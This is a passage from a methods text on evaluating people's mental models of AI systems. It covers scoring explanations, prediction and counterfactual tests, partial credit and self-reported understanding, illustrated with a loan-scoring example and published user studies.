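*Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends using more than one method, and suggests that 10 to 12 representative people are enough for the laborious ones. Each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, and Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes results hard to compare. At a minimum, two groups should answer the same questions in the same format if their scores will be compared.

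### Scoring an account

The examiner first divides the account into single claims, each of which can be true or false by itself. *Metrics for Explainable AI* does this with a three-sentence explanation of cruise control, which breaks down into six claims, such as that a magnet sits on the drive shaft. The loan tool's key also has six:

1. Every application starts at 30 points.
2. Having no missed payments adds 20.
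3. High income adds 10.
4. Having both adds a further 15.
5. The tool approves at 60 or more.
6. Nothing else affects the score.

Suppose a user makes five claims about the tool:

| User's claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| Every application starts at 30 points | True |
| Having no missed payments adds 20 | True |
| The tool approves at 60 or more | True |
| High income adds 20 | False, it adds 10 |
| The tool takes points off young applicants | False |

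The user's scores are then:

soundness = true claims / claims made = 3 / 5 = 60%

completeness = key claims stated / claims in the key = 3 / 6 = 50%

Each of Schrills and Franke's three types of error lowers one of these figures. A missing element, such as the 15-point bonus, lowers completeness. An irrelevant element, such as age, lowers soundness, as does a wrong relation between elements, such as a belief that high income cancels out a missed payment.

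Two raters should mark the claims independently, since many answers are less clear than these. One rater might accept "high income adds 20" because income does add points. If the other rejects it, they agree on four of the five claims, or 80 percent. Many studies instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of marks both raters gave divided by the number of distinct marks either gave. Here it is four divided by six, or 67 percent, because the disputed claim counts as two distinct marks. A report should name the measure of agreement as well as the figure. The disagreement also affects the user's scores, because the lenient rater would give 80 percent for soundness and 67 percent for completeness. The raters need a rule about whether amounts have to be right, and should agree on it while marking practice answers.

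The examiner has to make some other choices before anyone reads the answers. If the examiner treats the starting score and the pass mark as one claim, the user has two true claims out of four and covers two of the key's five. The scores fall to 50 and 40 percent, although the user knows as much as before. A true claim that is not in the key, such as that the payment record matters more than income, should count towards soundness only. If the job depends on the bonus, the examiner may also want to give it more weight than the starting score.

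The completeness of a free explanation gives a minimum estimate of what people know, because they don't say everything they know. Asking about the system's components afterwards, and scoring those answers separately, shows how much they left out.

Some researchers subtract the number of false claims from the number of true ones. The user above would get 3 − 2 = 1. Someone who said only that the tool approves at 60 would also get 1, with a soundness of 100 percent and a completeness of 17 percent. It is better to report both percentages, because they distinguish the first person, who needs correcting, from the second, who needs teaching.

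### Explanations that simplify or leave things out

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) used subtraction in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study that varied the soundness and completeness of explanations to see how they affected people's knowledge of a music recommender.

The recommender first found 15 listeners, among about 200,000, whose taste was similar to the user's, and used their favourites to choose artists. Then 100 decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of songs, voted on which songs by those artists the user would like. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had chosen each song.

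| Group | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | The real method, with examples from the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | No |
| Sound but incomplete | The real method, with examples from the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Complete but unsound | One tree with a single feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes |

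The people who received the full explanation had three of the four highest scores (the best was 8.4 out of 10), although the researchers had expected it to overwhelm them. Only they correctly described how the system chose songs. People with the more complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it did not, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the others. Sound but incomplete explanations helped little, and the people who received them had some of the lowest scores. Every participant assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its features.

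With only four or five people in each group, one unusual person could change the pattern. The scores also depend on how much people said, because the same correct statement could count again for each song. Two researchers coded two transcripts and reached 83 percent agreement on the Jaccard index, and then one of them coded the rest.

The answer key put two of the groups at a disadvantage. The researchers marked it as a mistake to say that the system followed a single path through one decision tree, but the medium group's explanation showed a single tree. People who read about a single feature had a similar problem, because they had to mention a combination of features to get credit for describing the song choice. Marking against the real recommender was right for finding out which explanations teach people about it, but a low score doesn't show that people misunderstood what they read. Marking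 each account against the explanation as well as the system would show whether they did. Someone whose account matches only the explanation needs a better explanation, while someone whose account matches neither probably didn't understand the explanation.

### Beliefs that change and beliefs that don't

Tullio and colleagues followed eight employees of a university's human resources department for six weeks, long enough to see which of their beliefs about an AI system changed. Screens outside their managers' offices showed how interruptible each manager was, on a colour scale from red to green. The software had learned to estimate this from the managers' own hourly reports, combined with data such as keyboard activity and sound. The researchers interviewed the employees once before installing the screens and four times afterwards.

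The employees listed fewer and fewer sources of information as the study went on, but the average number of correct ones hardly changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. A larger share of what they listed was therefore correct, but their knowledge of the inputs was no more complete, a difference that a single "accuracy" score would have hidden.

People's reasons were not always good. One employee correctly ruled out cameras because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the screen had not changed after a conversation in the manager's office. Scoring only the conclusions would give the first employee credit for a lucky guess about company policy.

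Beliefs about how the software combined its inputs barely changed. Two people thought it applied a short list of rules, two thought it recognised activities and ranked them, and three thought it compared current activity with an average, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the screen was red and the manager was free, this person assumed the manager had forgotten to press the key. The four people whose screens also displayed the relevant features did not have noticeably better mental models than the other four, though a comparison of groups this small could detect only a large difference.

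This is a reason to ask separately which inputs the system uses and how it combines them. A person can list the inputs almost perfectly and still think that a human makes the decision. The repeated interviews may also have affected the results, because some employees thought discussing the system with colleagues would be cheating and avoided it.

### Describing a game-playing agent

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course, enough for statistical comparisons, and showed them 14 of the agent's decisions. One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's predictions. A third saw bars showing how many points the agent expected from each kind of reward, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, everyone described the steps in the agent's method.

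Each of the four intended concepts was worth 25 percent. People earned a little extra for subtler points and lost a little for misconceptions. Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90.2 percent of the codes. One researcher coded the rest. The comparison between groups changed little when the researchers tried several weights for the extras and deductions.

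People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). The published figures imply that the explanations accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in scores among people in these two groups. People who saw the reward bars, with or without the maps, also scored higher than those who didn't (*p* = 0.012). The evidence that the maps helped was weaker (*p* = 0.086).

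The individual codes are more informative than the totals. Only 46 people mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, and 36 of them had seen the reward bars. Some of the others probably thought it too obvious to mention, since points are the aim of most games. Those who saw the bars may also have picked up the wording from the tutorial, which described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Only eight people described the agent's "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars. The scoring rubric treated such details as extra credit, so someone could get full marks without noticing the agent's most serious flaw. A rubric for auditors would need to put noticing such flaws first.

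### How people explain language models

With language models, which answers count as correct depends heavily on what the examiner means by "the system". In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) meant the chatbot and the services connected to it. They asked 21 people to book a hotel through ChatGPT, which used an extension from the travel company Expedia, and through Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search. The participants then thought aloud while drawing where they believed their data went.

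Wang and colleagues found four mental models, which differed in the role people gave the chatbot. Some people, for example, thought of it as a representative of its parent company. People had simpler and more consistent ideas about ChatGPT's arrangement with outside companies than about Google's, and trusted it more. These drawings are evidence of what people know about data flows, which matters for privacy, but a person could draw them perfectly without knowing how the model produces a sentence.

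*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) studies students' understanding of how language models produce text. Students explained why the models sometimes write things that are wrong or strange, then trained a small model themselves and explained it again. The researchers sorted 162 pairs of answers into eight categories. After the training exercise, mentions of misconceptions, such as that the model searches the web or mistranslates from English to Finnish, fell from 37 to 10, and students more often gave reasons such as too little training data.

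The drop in mentions is encouraging, but a student who has just trained a model has something new to write about and may leave out an old misconception without having given it up. Asking students directly whether the model searches the web would settle this. The answer key must specify a system, because the small model did not search the web but many commercial chatbots now do.

Many people explain chatbots in two ways at once. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that users described the chatbot as if it had a mind while recognising that it was statistical. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), informal and technical accounts can coexist in researchers and policymakers as well as in lay users. If someone answers "it predicts words, but it wanted to keep me talking", the rater should therefore ask whether "wanted"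 is a figure of speech and, if it isn't, code the two claims separately.

People's explanations may also depend on whether the system is behaving normally. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which people encountered nonsensical output. Those with a computer science background or long experience of language models treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord and found it uncanny. An interview that covers only ordinary answers could miss this difference, so it is worth including at least one strange output.

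### Why a general AI-literacy test is not enough

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* found that studies either evaluate people's understanding of a specific system or explore lay theories about a whole class of systems. A general test of AI knowledge, which examiners may use in the hope of saving work, belongs with the second group, whatever system the person uses.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a short quiz of this kind, which checked whether participants had understood an explanation of how language models work. One question asks for the name of the mechanism models use to understand the context of a sentence ("attention"). Another asks how models usually select the next word, with separate answer options for always taking the most probable word and for sampling from the most probable ones.

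Both questions are about language models in general, not a particular chatbot. Most language models use attention, so knowing the term doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Developers can change how a model selects the next word, so "sampling" can be right about models in general and wrong about the one someone is using. Another question, on how models generate text, has "by using search engines" as a possible answer. That is wrong about the basic mechanism, but a user who picks it may be thinking, correctly, of a chatbot that looks things up before it replies.

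An expert in machine learning could answer every quiz question correctly without knowing about the loan tool's 15-point bonus, and a clerk who knows the tool's whole rule might never have heard of attention mechanisms. General knowledge can help people learn about a system. Someone who knows that features can interact may think to look for a bonus, though they would still have to find it.

An examiner can check whether the test measures knowledge of the system by giving it to a few people who know a lot about AI but have never seen the system. If they do as well as the people who use the system, the questions measure general knowledge of AI. The questions to keep are those whose answers would change if the lender bought a different tool.

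## Testing whether people can predict the system's outputs

In a prediction test, the examiner shows a person an input, asks what the system will do with it, and then runs the system to get the answer. Marking a person's description of the system would require a complete account of how it works, which nobody has for most AI systems. A prediction test doesn't require one, which helps explain why it is so common in explainable AI.

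Researchers call these tests simulation because the person has to run the system in their head. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given input, such as the loan tool's decision on an applicant with missed payments and a high income. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts the output after a given change to the input, or finds a change that would alter the output.

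### Setting up the test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early controlled comparison of explanation methods, and their procedure is still a good template. In their forward test, each person studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations, and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds is the estimated effect of the explanations.

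The choice of cases matters because people can often predict an accurate model's outputs by working out the right answers themselves. One of Hase and Bansal's models classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81 percent of the time. On a random sample of reviews, someone who always classified the reviews correctly would correctly predict about 81 percent of the model's outputs without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that the model was right on about half of them, which lowers this person's score to about 50 percent. But a balanced sample contains far more of the model's mistakes than people see in normal use, so the score doesn't measure how often they would predict the model correctly there.

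The examiner also has to make sure explanations don't reveal the answer. LIME, a method that explains one output by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour on similar inputs, displays the model's predicted probability. Anyone who sees this for the case they are predicting can read off the output. Hase and Bansal therefore explained only the study examples in the forward test, and people could not look back at them while predicting. In the counterfactual test, people saw the explanation of the original input while predicting the output for an edited version. This doesn't reveal the answer, but it tests whether people can use an explanation they can see, rather than whether they remember it.

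Hase and Bansal go a little too far in attributing any improvement between the rounds to the explanations alone, because people also studied the examples and answered the same questions twice. A control group that repeats both rounds without explanations would show how much of the gain comes from practice.

Participants should have to answer every question. If they can skip some, they will answer only where the explanation method applies, and a method that explains only a few kinds of input may look better than it is.

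Finally, the examiner should correct for chance:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a clerk correctly predicts 16 of the loan tool's 20 decisions, or 80 percent. If half the cases are approvals, guessing gives 50 percent and the clerk's corrected score is 60 percent. If the four types of applicant appear equally often, someone who always answers "not approved" gets 75 percent, and with that as the chance level, the clerk's corrected score is 20 percent. When people have to find a change that alters the output, the examiner can estimate the chance level by making random changes and counting how many alter it.

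### Five explanation methods compared

Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other methods. Anchor lists conditions under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that eventually reverses the prediction. The prototype method shows a similar known example, and the composite method combines the other four. Besides the film reviews, Hase and Bansal used census records, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students with some background in computing or statistics completed 39 tests.

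The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the 95 percent margin of error. The two pairs of columns divide the same answers in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
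| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME's on income records and the prototype method's on counterfactual questions, are statistically significant. Even if no method had any effect, about one comparison in 20 would pass the usual threshold by chance, so neither result is secure. The margins of error are also wide enough that the study could have missed useful improvements. It is therefore stronger evidence that explanations can easily fail to help than that any particular method is useless.

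One of the test items shows how an explanation can fail. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. People had to predict its rating after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The model rated the edited sentence negative. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, which doesn't apply to a sentence without that word. LIME gave all the changed words tiny weights, which gave readers no reason to expect a different rating. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after people had seen explanations. The edited sentence is also one no reviewer would write, a common problem when a program generates the changes.

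People also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions.

### A test in three phases

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) used a similar test to compare two ways of presenting the same explanations. One group received them all in a report. The other group chose questions from a list in a chat window, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one changed.

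The first phase measured participants' intuition by having them judge from ten census records whether each person had a high income, without any information about the model. In the second, they predicted the model's output for each of ten more records before seeing the real output and the explanations. After each record, they predicted the output for a slightly altered version of it. In the third phase, they returned to the original ten records and predicted the model's outputs without help. Mindlin and colleagues describe this final score as a measure of "deep enabledness", Buschmeier and colleagues' term for flexible know-how.

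The group that chose its own questions did better in the final phase (*p* = 0.004). Judging from the published statistics, a randomly chosen member of this group would beat a randomly chosen member of the other group about 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half a win. The test also appears to have been one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a *p* value of about 0.007. The groups did not differ significantly in the second phase or in how well they thought they understood the model.

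The researchers marked the first phase against people's real incomes and the third against the model's predictions, so the first is not a true baseline for the third. Someone whose intuition happened to match the model's mistakes would lose points in the first phase and gain them in the third without having learned anything. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups, because the researchers marked both groups the same way.

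The exclusions are a bigger concern. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. As an attention check, they added a random attribute called "work-life balance", which had no effect on the model, and excluded people who used it to justify their final predictions. But people might also have used it because they misunderstood the model, so the check may have removed some of the people whom the explanations had not helped.

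The researchers allowed for some records being harder than others by using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In the simple form of the model, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. This form assumes that the chance falls towards zero as questions get harder, but someone guessing between two options is still right half the time. A version with a minimum chance of success therefore suits two-option tests better. If everyone answers the same questions, the simple form ranks people in the same order as counting correct answers, so it is most useful when people answer different questions.

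A trial run with 80 students had already led to changes in the cases. The students had trouble remembering numerical thresholds from medical records and could not apply what they had learned to test cases that differed too much from the examples. Making the cases more similar solved this, but it also made the main study weaker evidence of how people predict unfamiliar cases.

### How people work out a prediction

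To find out how people make these predictions, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting the output of a small neural network. The network classified wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible, but the researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that the students could not rely on what they already knew about them. The explanations of the network were simpler models that imitated it. One kind gave each attribute a weight, and the other was a decision tree with a threshold at each branch.

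The researchers identified seven strategies:

| Task | Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Approximate calculation | Multiplies the main values by their weights and roughly adds them up |
| Forward | Feature attribution | Remembers which attributes count for or against a class and judges by how high they look |
| Forward | Following the tree | Compares each value with its threshold and takes the matching branch |
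| Counterfactual | Inverse calculation | Works out how far the total must move and divides by one attribute's weight |
| Counterfactual | Inverse feature attribution | Moves an influential attribute until the balance seems to tip |
| Counterfactual | Crossing a threshold | Moves a value just past a threshold in the tree |
| Counterfactual | Availability heuristic | Repeats a change from an earlier case |

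One student, for example, needed to lower the total by 290. The student saw that height had a weight of 90 and reduced the height by a little over 3. Another student always changed the same attribute because its weight was large. Both students can get the same mushroom right, but only the first has worked out how large the change needs to be.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 340 people online, each on 40 forward and 40 counterfactual cases. People who had learned the rules predicted 78.7 percent of the mushroom cases correctly when they could see the tree, but only 63.9 percent when they couldn't. For wine, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 percent. People who had learned the weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them. A test that left the explanation on the screen would therefore have overestimated how much people remembered about the rules.

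Rules worked better in some conditions and weights in others. When people could see the explanation, they predicted the system's outputs for mushrooms more accurately with rules than with weights, which gave 65.6 percent accuracy. For wine, people who had to remember the explanation did better with weights, at 72.3 percent.

Finding a change that altered the network's output was harder. In the wine task, people succeeded in 43.6 percent of cases with weights and 26.8 percent with rules. These figures are not directly comparable with the forward scores, where guessing gives 50 percent, and some of the failures were probably due to the explanation rather than to people's understanding of it. The researchers chose cases in which the simpler model agreed with the network 90 percent of the time, but its thresholds differed from the network's. They had also told people to change the attribute as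 little as possible, so someone who understood the tree perfectly could move a value just past the tree's threshold and still fail because the network's boundary lay further away.

The researchers estimated which strategies the larger group used by building a computer model of how people trade accuracy against time when reasoning, and fitting it to each person's answers. By this estimate, people with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43 percent of counterfactual cases, even though this was the least accurate strategy. The figure is inferred, because nobody in the larger study had to explain their reasoning. An examiner who needs to know which strategies people use should ask for their reasons after at least some of the cases.

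### Two rules that give the same decisions

People can also predict every output correctly from a false belief about the system. Suppose a user of the loan tool thinks every application starts at 20 points and gains 25 for each of the two advantages. The starting score and both weights are wrong, and the user doesn't know about the interaction.

| No missed payments | High income | Real score | Imagined score | Decision at 60 under both | Real decision at 48 | Imagined decision at 48 |
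|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 | 20 | Not approved | Not approved | Not approved |
| Yes | No | 50 | 45 | Not approved | Approved | Not approved |
| No | Yes | 40 | 45 | Not approved | Not approved | Not approved |
| Yes | Yes | 75 | 70 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

At the real threshold of 60, this user predicts all four decisions correctly. Counterfactual questions about applicants don't help either, because changing an applicant's record or income only turns one row of the table into another, and the user is right about every row. Asking more questions of the same kind would only make the examiner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

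The examiner can expose the mistake by asking about a change to the tool itself. If the lender lowers the threshold to 48, the tool approves an applicant with no missed payments and a low income, who has 50 points. The user expects a refusal because they think this applicant has 45 points. Questions about changes to a system can therefore reveal false beliefs that no question about its current outputs would reveal.

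The true and false beliefs must lead to different predictions about the change. A threshold of 55 would not distinguish them, because both rules would still approve only the strongest applicant. A threshold of 44 would expose a different mistake, because the user would expect the tool to approve an applicant with a high income and missed payments, whose real score is only 40. The examiner should list the likely misconceptions, then look for changes about which they would lead to wrong predictions.

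With a neural network, the examiner usually can't ask about a single weight, but can ask what would happen if the developer removed an input or trained the network on different data. To find out the answer, the examiner has to make the change and run the new system, which may be expensive.

### Giving credit for near misses

Asking the user to predict the score instead of the decision would also have exposed their false rule, because the imagined scores are wrong by 10, 5, 5 and 5 points. Asking for a more detailed output makes people less likely to be right for the wrong reason, but it also makes the prediction harder. If a system can do dozens of different things, nearly everyone may fail to predict exactly what it does.

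In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people to predict four moves by an agent playing a larger version of noughts and crosses, with 36 squares and four in a row needed to win. The four moves were predicted correctly by 10, 3, 3 and 80 people respectively. The first three results show a floor effect, where almost everyone fails, and the last shows a ceiling effect, where almost everyone succeeds. Both effects leave little room for one group to do better than another.

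The researchers proposed giving partial credit based on the agent's own evaluation of each move, which here was its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing:

loss in value = value of the agent's move − value of the predicted move

For the first move, the agent valued its choice at 0.2118 and the next-best square at 0.2009, so someone who predicted the next-best square had a loss of only 0.0109. For the second move, predicting the next-best square gave a loss of 0.0427, because the agent had a clearer preference. Loss in rank counts only how many places the predicted move is below the agent's choice, so it was 1 in both cases. The researchers also converted ranks into letter grades and proposed a way to compare the agent's ranking of moves with the order in which a group of people favoured them.

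Groups given different explanations did not differ significantly when their predictions were scored as right or wrong, but scoring by loss in rank showed a significant difference for the first move (*p* = 0.042). People who saw one pair of explanations predicted moves that averaged 15.4 places below the agent's choice, barely better than the average of about 17 expected from picking squares at random. A reanalysis of the predictions from Anderson and colleagues' tank game, which had only four possible actions, found no differences under either kind of scoring.

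Koujalgi and colleagues admit that going from no significant differences to one is a modest gain. They distinguish floor and ceiling effects that the scoring creates from real ones. For example, if almost everyone sees that a move wins the game, no scoring method should make them look different. Letter grades moved scores for the second and third predictions from the floor to the ceiling, because most people had chosen squares that the agent also ranked highly.

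Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, found partial credit more useful when they compared two versions of an agent's explanations with 69 people. Loss in value, the partial-credit measure, showed visible differences between the versions on six of 17 predictions, while right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference on one. In three of the six, a popular new display of the agent's top five moves had misled people. It listed the agent's options from its previous turn, which were a good guide until the latest move changed the course of the game. People with the display then often predicted a move from the outdated list.

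Partial credit can also reward skill at the game. If the agent plays well, a good player can predict strong moves and lose little credit without knowing how this agent differs from others. Asking people what they would do themselves, as well as what they expect the agent to do, helps separate skill at the game from knowledge of the agent.

### Predicting where a language model will succeed

Predicting whether a language model's answer will be right helps people decide what to use the model for. They rarely need to predict the exact words of the answer.

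Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 kinds of task. People did not change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that were likely to change them. People generally revised their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

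The researchers trained a small language model to imitate these judgments and compared its estimates with the real answers of eight models. They scored each of the eight by weighted accuracy, where mistakes count more the surer a person wants to be before using the model. A wrong answer counts as much as a right one for someone who requires 50 percent confidence, and 99 times as much for someone who requires 99 percent.

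| Model | Weighted accuracy, 50% confidence required | Weighted accuracy, 99% confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, came first on the easier standard and last on the stricter one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident. Llama-2, for instance, correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, so people expected it to get an almost identical question right, but it failed.

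The reversal is much smaller than it sounds. At the stricter standard, the measure mostly reflects how likely people thought the model was to answer correctly on questions it got wrong. That figure was a little over 60 percent for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, and the difference between them may be due to sampling error. All eight models are also long out of date. The more lasting finding is that people expect, sometimes wrongly, that a model that can answer one question can answer similar ones, as they would with a person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they did not.

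People also use themselves as a guide to what a model will do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had people make economic choices involving risk, delayed payments and generosity, and then paid them for accurately predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. Individual predictions also leaned towards the person's own choice. The researchers describe this with a simple equation:

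prediction = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × model's difference from the average

Here *ρ* measures how far people project their own preferences onto the model, and *r* measures how much they anticipate of the model's difference from people. Perfect prediction means *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose the average person would give away $40 of $100, the model would give $50, and a user would give $20. With *ρ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, the user predicts (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 40) + (0.2 × 10) = $32. Someone who would give away $50 might make a much better prediction without knowing any more about the model. As in the film-review test, the examiner therefore needs to know how the people being tested would answer for themselves.

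He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted the model better. People projected their own preferences onto other people about as much as onto the model, but predicted other people's choices much more accurately.

Predicting behaviour over a whole conversation is harder because the model's behaviour can shift. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, asked 246 people to read a chatbot's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it, and predict how strongly the chatbot would show six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. Participants then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Everyone did this once without help. In a second session with a different prompt, some people also saw a chart of the traits, which either stayed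 fixed or changed with each message. The researchers calculated the chart from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

Both charts brought people's ratings closer to the right answers, and the changing chart helped more. A control group did both sessions without a chart, so practice can't explain the improvement. However, the right answers were scores calculated from the activations, and the charts displayed those same scores. People who used the chart to predict the chatbot's behaviour before the conversation could therefore see the answer, and Karny and colleagues treat these predictions mainly as a check that people could read the chart. The ratings after the conversation are a better test, but someone could still do well by remembering the changing chart. Comparing people's ratings with independent judges' ratings of what the chatbot wrote would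 have shown whether people had become better at predicting its behaviour. A fairer test of learning would also include a final conversation without the chart.

### Where prediction belongs

Researchers disagree about which kind of understanding these tests measure. Mindlin and colleagues count prediction as functional understanding, which they describe as what enables someone to operate a system, following a distinction made by Kulesza and colleagues. Hase and Bansal use much the same task but write that being able to predict a model's outputs indicates that a person understands why the model produces them, which is closer to structural understanding. Speith and colleagues list prediction as a separate ability.

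It is best to keep prediction separate from both operational and structural understanding. The user with the false loan rule shows that someone can predict perfectly without structural understanding. Prediction doesn't require operational understanding either, because the examiner has already filled in the inputs and the person never has to deal with late payments or disputed records. A good clerk may never need to predict a score, since the tool displays it once the clerk enters the answers.

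How well someone predicts a system's outputs is useful evidence of how well they can operate it when their job depends on such predictions. People who delegate work to an agent have to decide what to hand over before they see the result, and people who check a system's advice need to know where it tends to be wrong. But better prediction does not guarantee better decisions even in these jobs, so the examiner should test the decisions as well.

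Predictions are the most convincing evidence of structural understanding when the questions concern changes to the system and people also explain their answers. Hamid and colleagues, for example, scored people's predictions separately from their written accounts of how the agent worked. For the loan tool, an examiner could ask what would happen at a threshold of 48 and then ask for the applicant's score. Someone who says that the applicant with no missed payments and a low income would pass with 50 points has shown much more understanding than someone who only says "approved".

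## Asking people how well they understand

The easiest way to measure people's understanding is to ask them to rate it. For example, a clerk might rate the statement "I understand how the tool reaches its decisions" from 1 to 7. This takes seconds and needs no answer key, test cases or working system. The rating measures how well the clerk believes they understand the tool, and that belief can be wrong. It is still useful to know, because people who think they understand a system have little reason to check the manual or ask for help.

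Many studies measure only how well people believe they understand. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated AI explanations. Of the 33 that measured understanding, 17 relied entirely on participants' own ratings. Only two used questionnaires to assess participants' mental models.

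### What rating items ask

The review lists the items researchers used. The four below come from studies of medical AI systems, including CORONET and RadiologyAI. The last column gives one way an examiner could check each rating.

| Item | What people rate | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| "The scatterplot with all patients is easy to interpret" | Reading the explanation | Ask what one of the points means |
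| "It was easy for me to understand the inner workings of RadiologyAI" | Structural understanding | Mark a description against an answer key |
| "Based on the explanation I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | Prediction | Show another patient and ask for the output |
| "I understand when and why CORONET may provide the wrong recommendation in some cases" | Knowing where the system errs | Mix right and wrong recommendations and see which ones people reject |

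A high rating on one of these items is weak evidence for the others. In one study from the review, most of the experts found the charts easy to read and could pick out the main factors behind a cancer diagnosis, but still did not understand how the model worked. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues therefore treat understanding an explanation and understanding the model as separate properties.

Wording can also cause problems. The CORONET item covers both "when" and "why", so a doctor who knows which patients the system gets wrong, but not the reason, has no good answer. Another item is about whether the explanation helped the person understand how the system generates its prediction. Someone who already knew can truthfully disagree, and their answer will look like that of someone who understood nothing. Most of the studies used their own questions and almost none reused questions from earlier work,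 so a 5 in one study may mean something different from a 5 in another.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The main problem with asking people is that they overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, and better wording doesn't solve this. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this overestimation in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate their understanding of devices and natural phenomena, then had them explain how these worked, answer diagnostic questions and read an expert's account. People consistently lowered their ratings along the way. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

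According to Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, people overestimate their knowledge of complex causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as baking. Structural understanding is knowledge of a mechanism, while much of operational understanding is knowledge of procedures, so clerks are likely to overrate how well they know the loan tool's rule more than how well they can process an application.

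Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes, all of which could affect a loan clerk:

- People who can name a system's parts often think they know how the parts work together. A clerk who knows that the tool uses payment record and income may feel that this is most of the story.
- People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen, such as a chart on the screen.
- It is hard to say what a complete explanation would contain, whereas anyone can tell whether they have managed to book a flight.
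- Most people rarely practise explaining complicated things.

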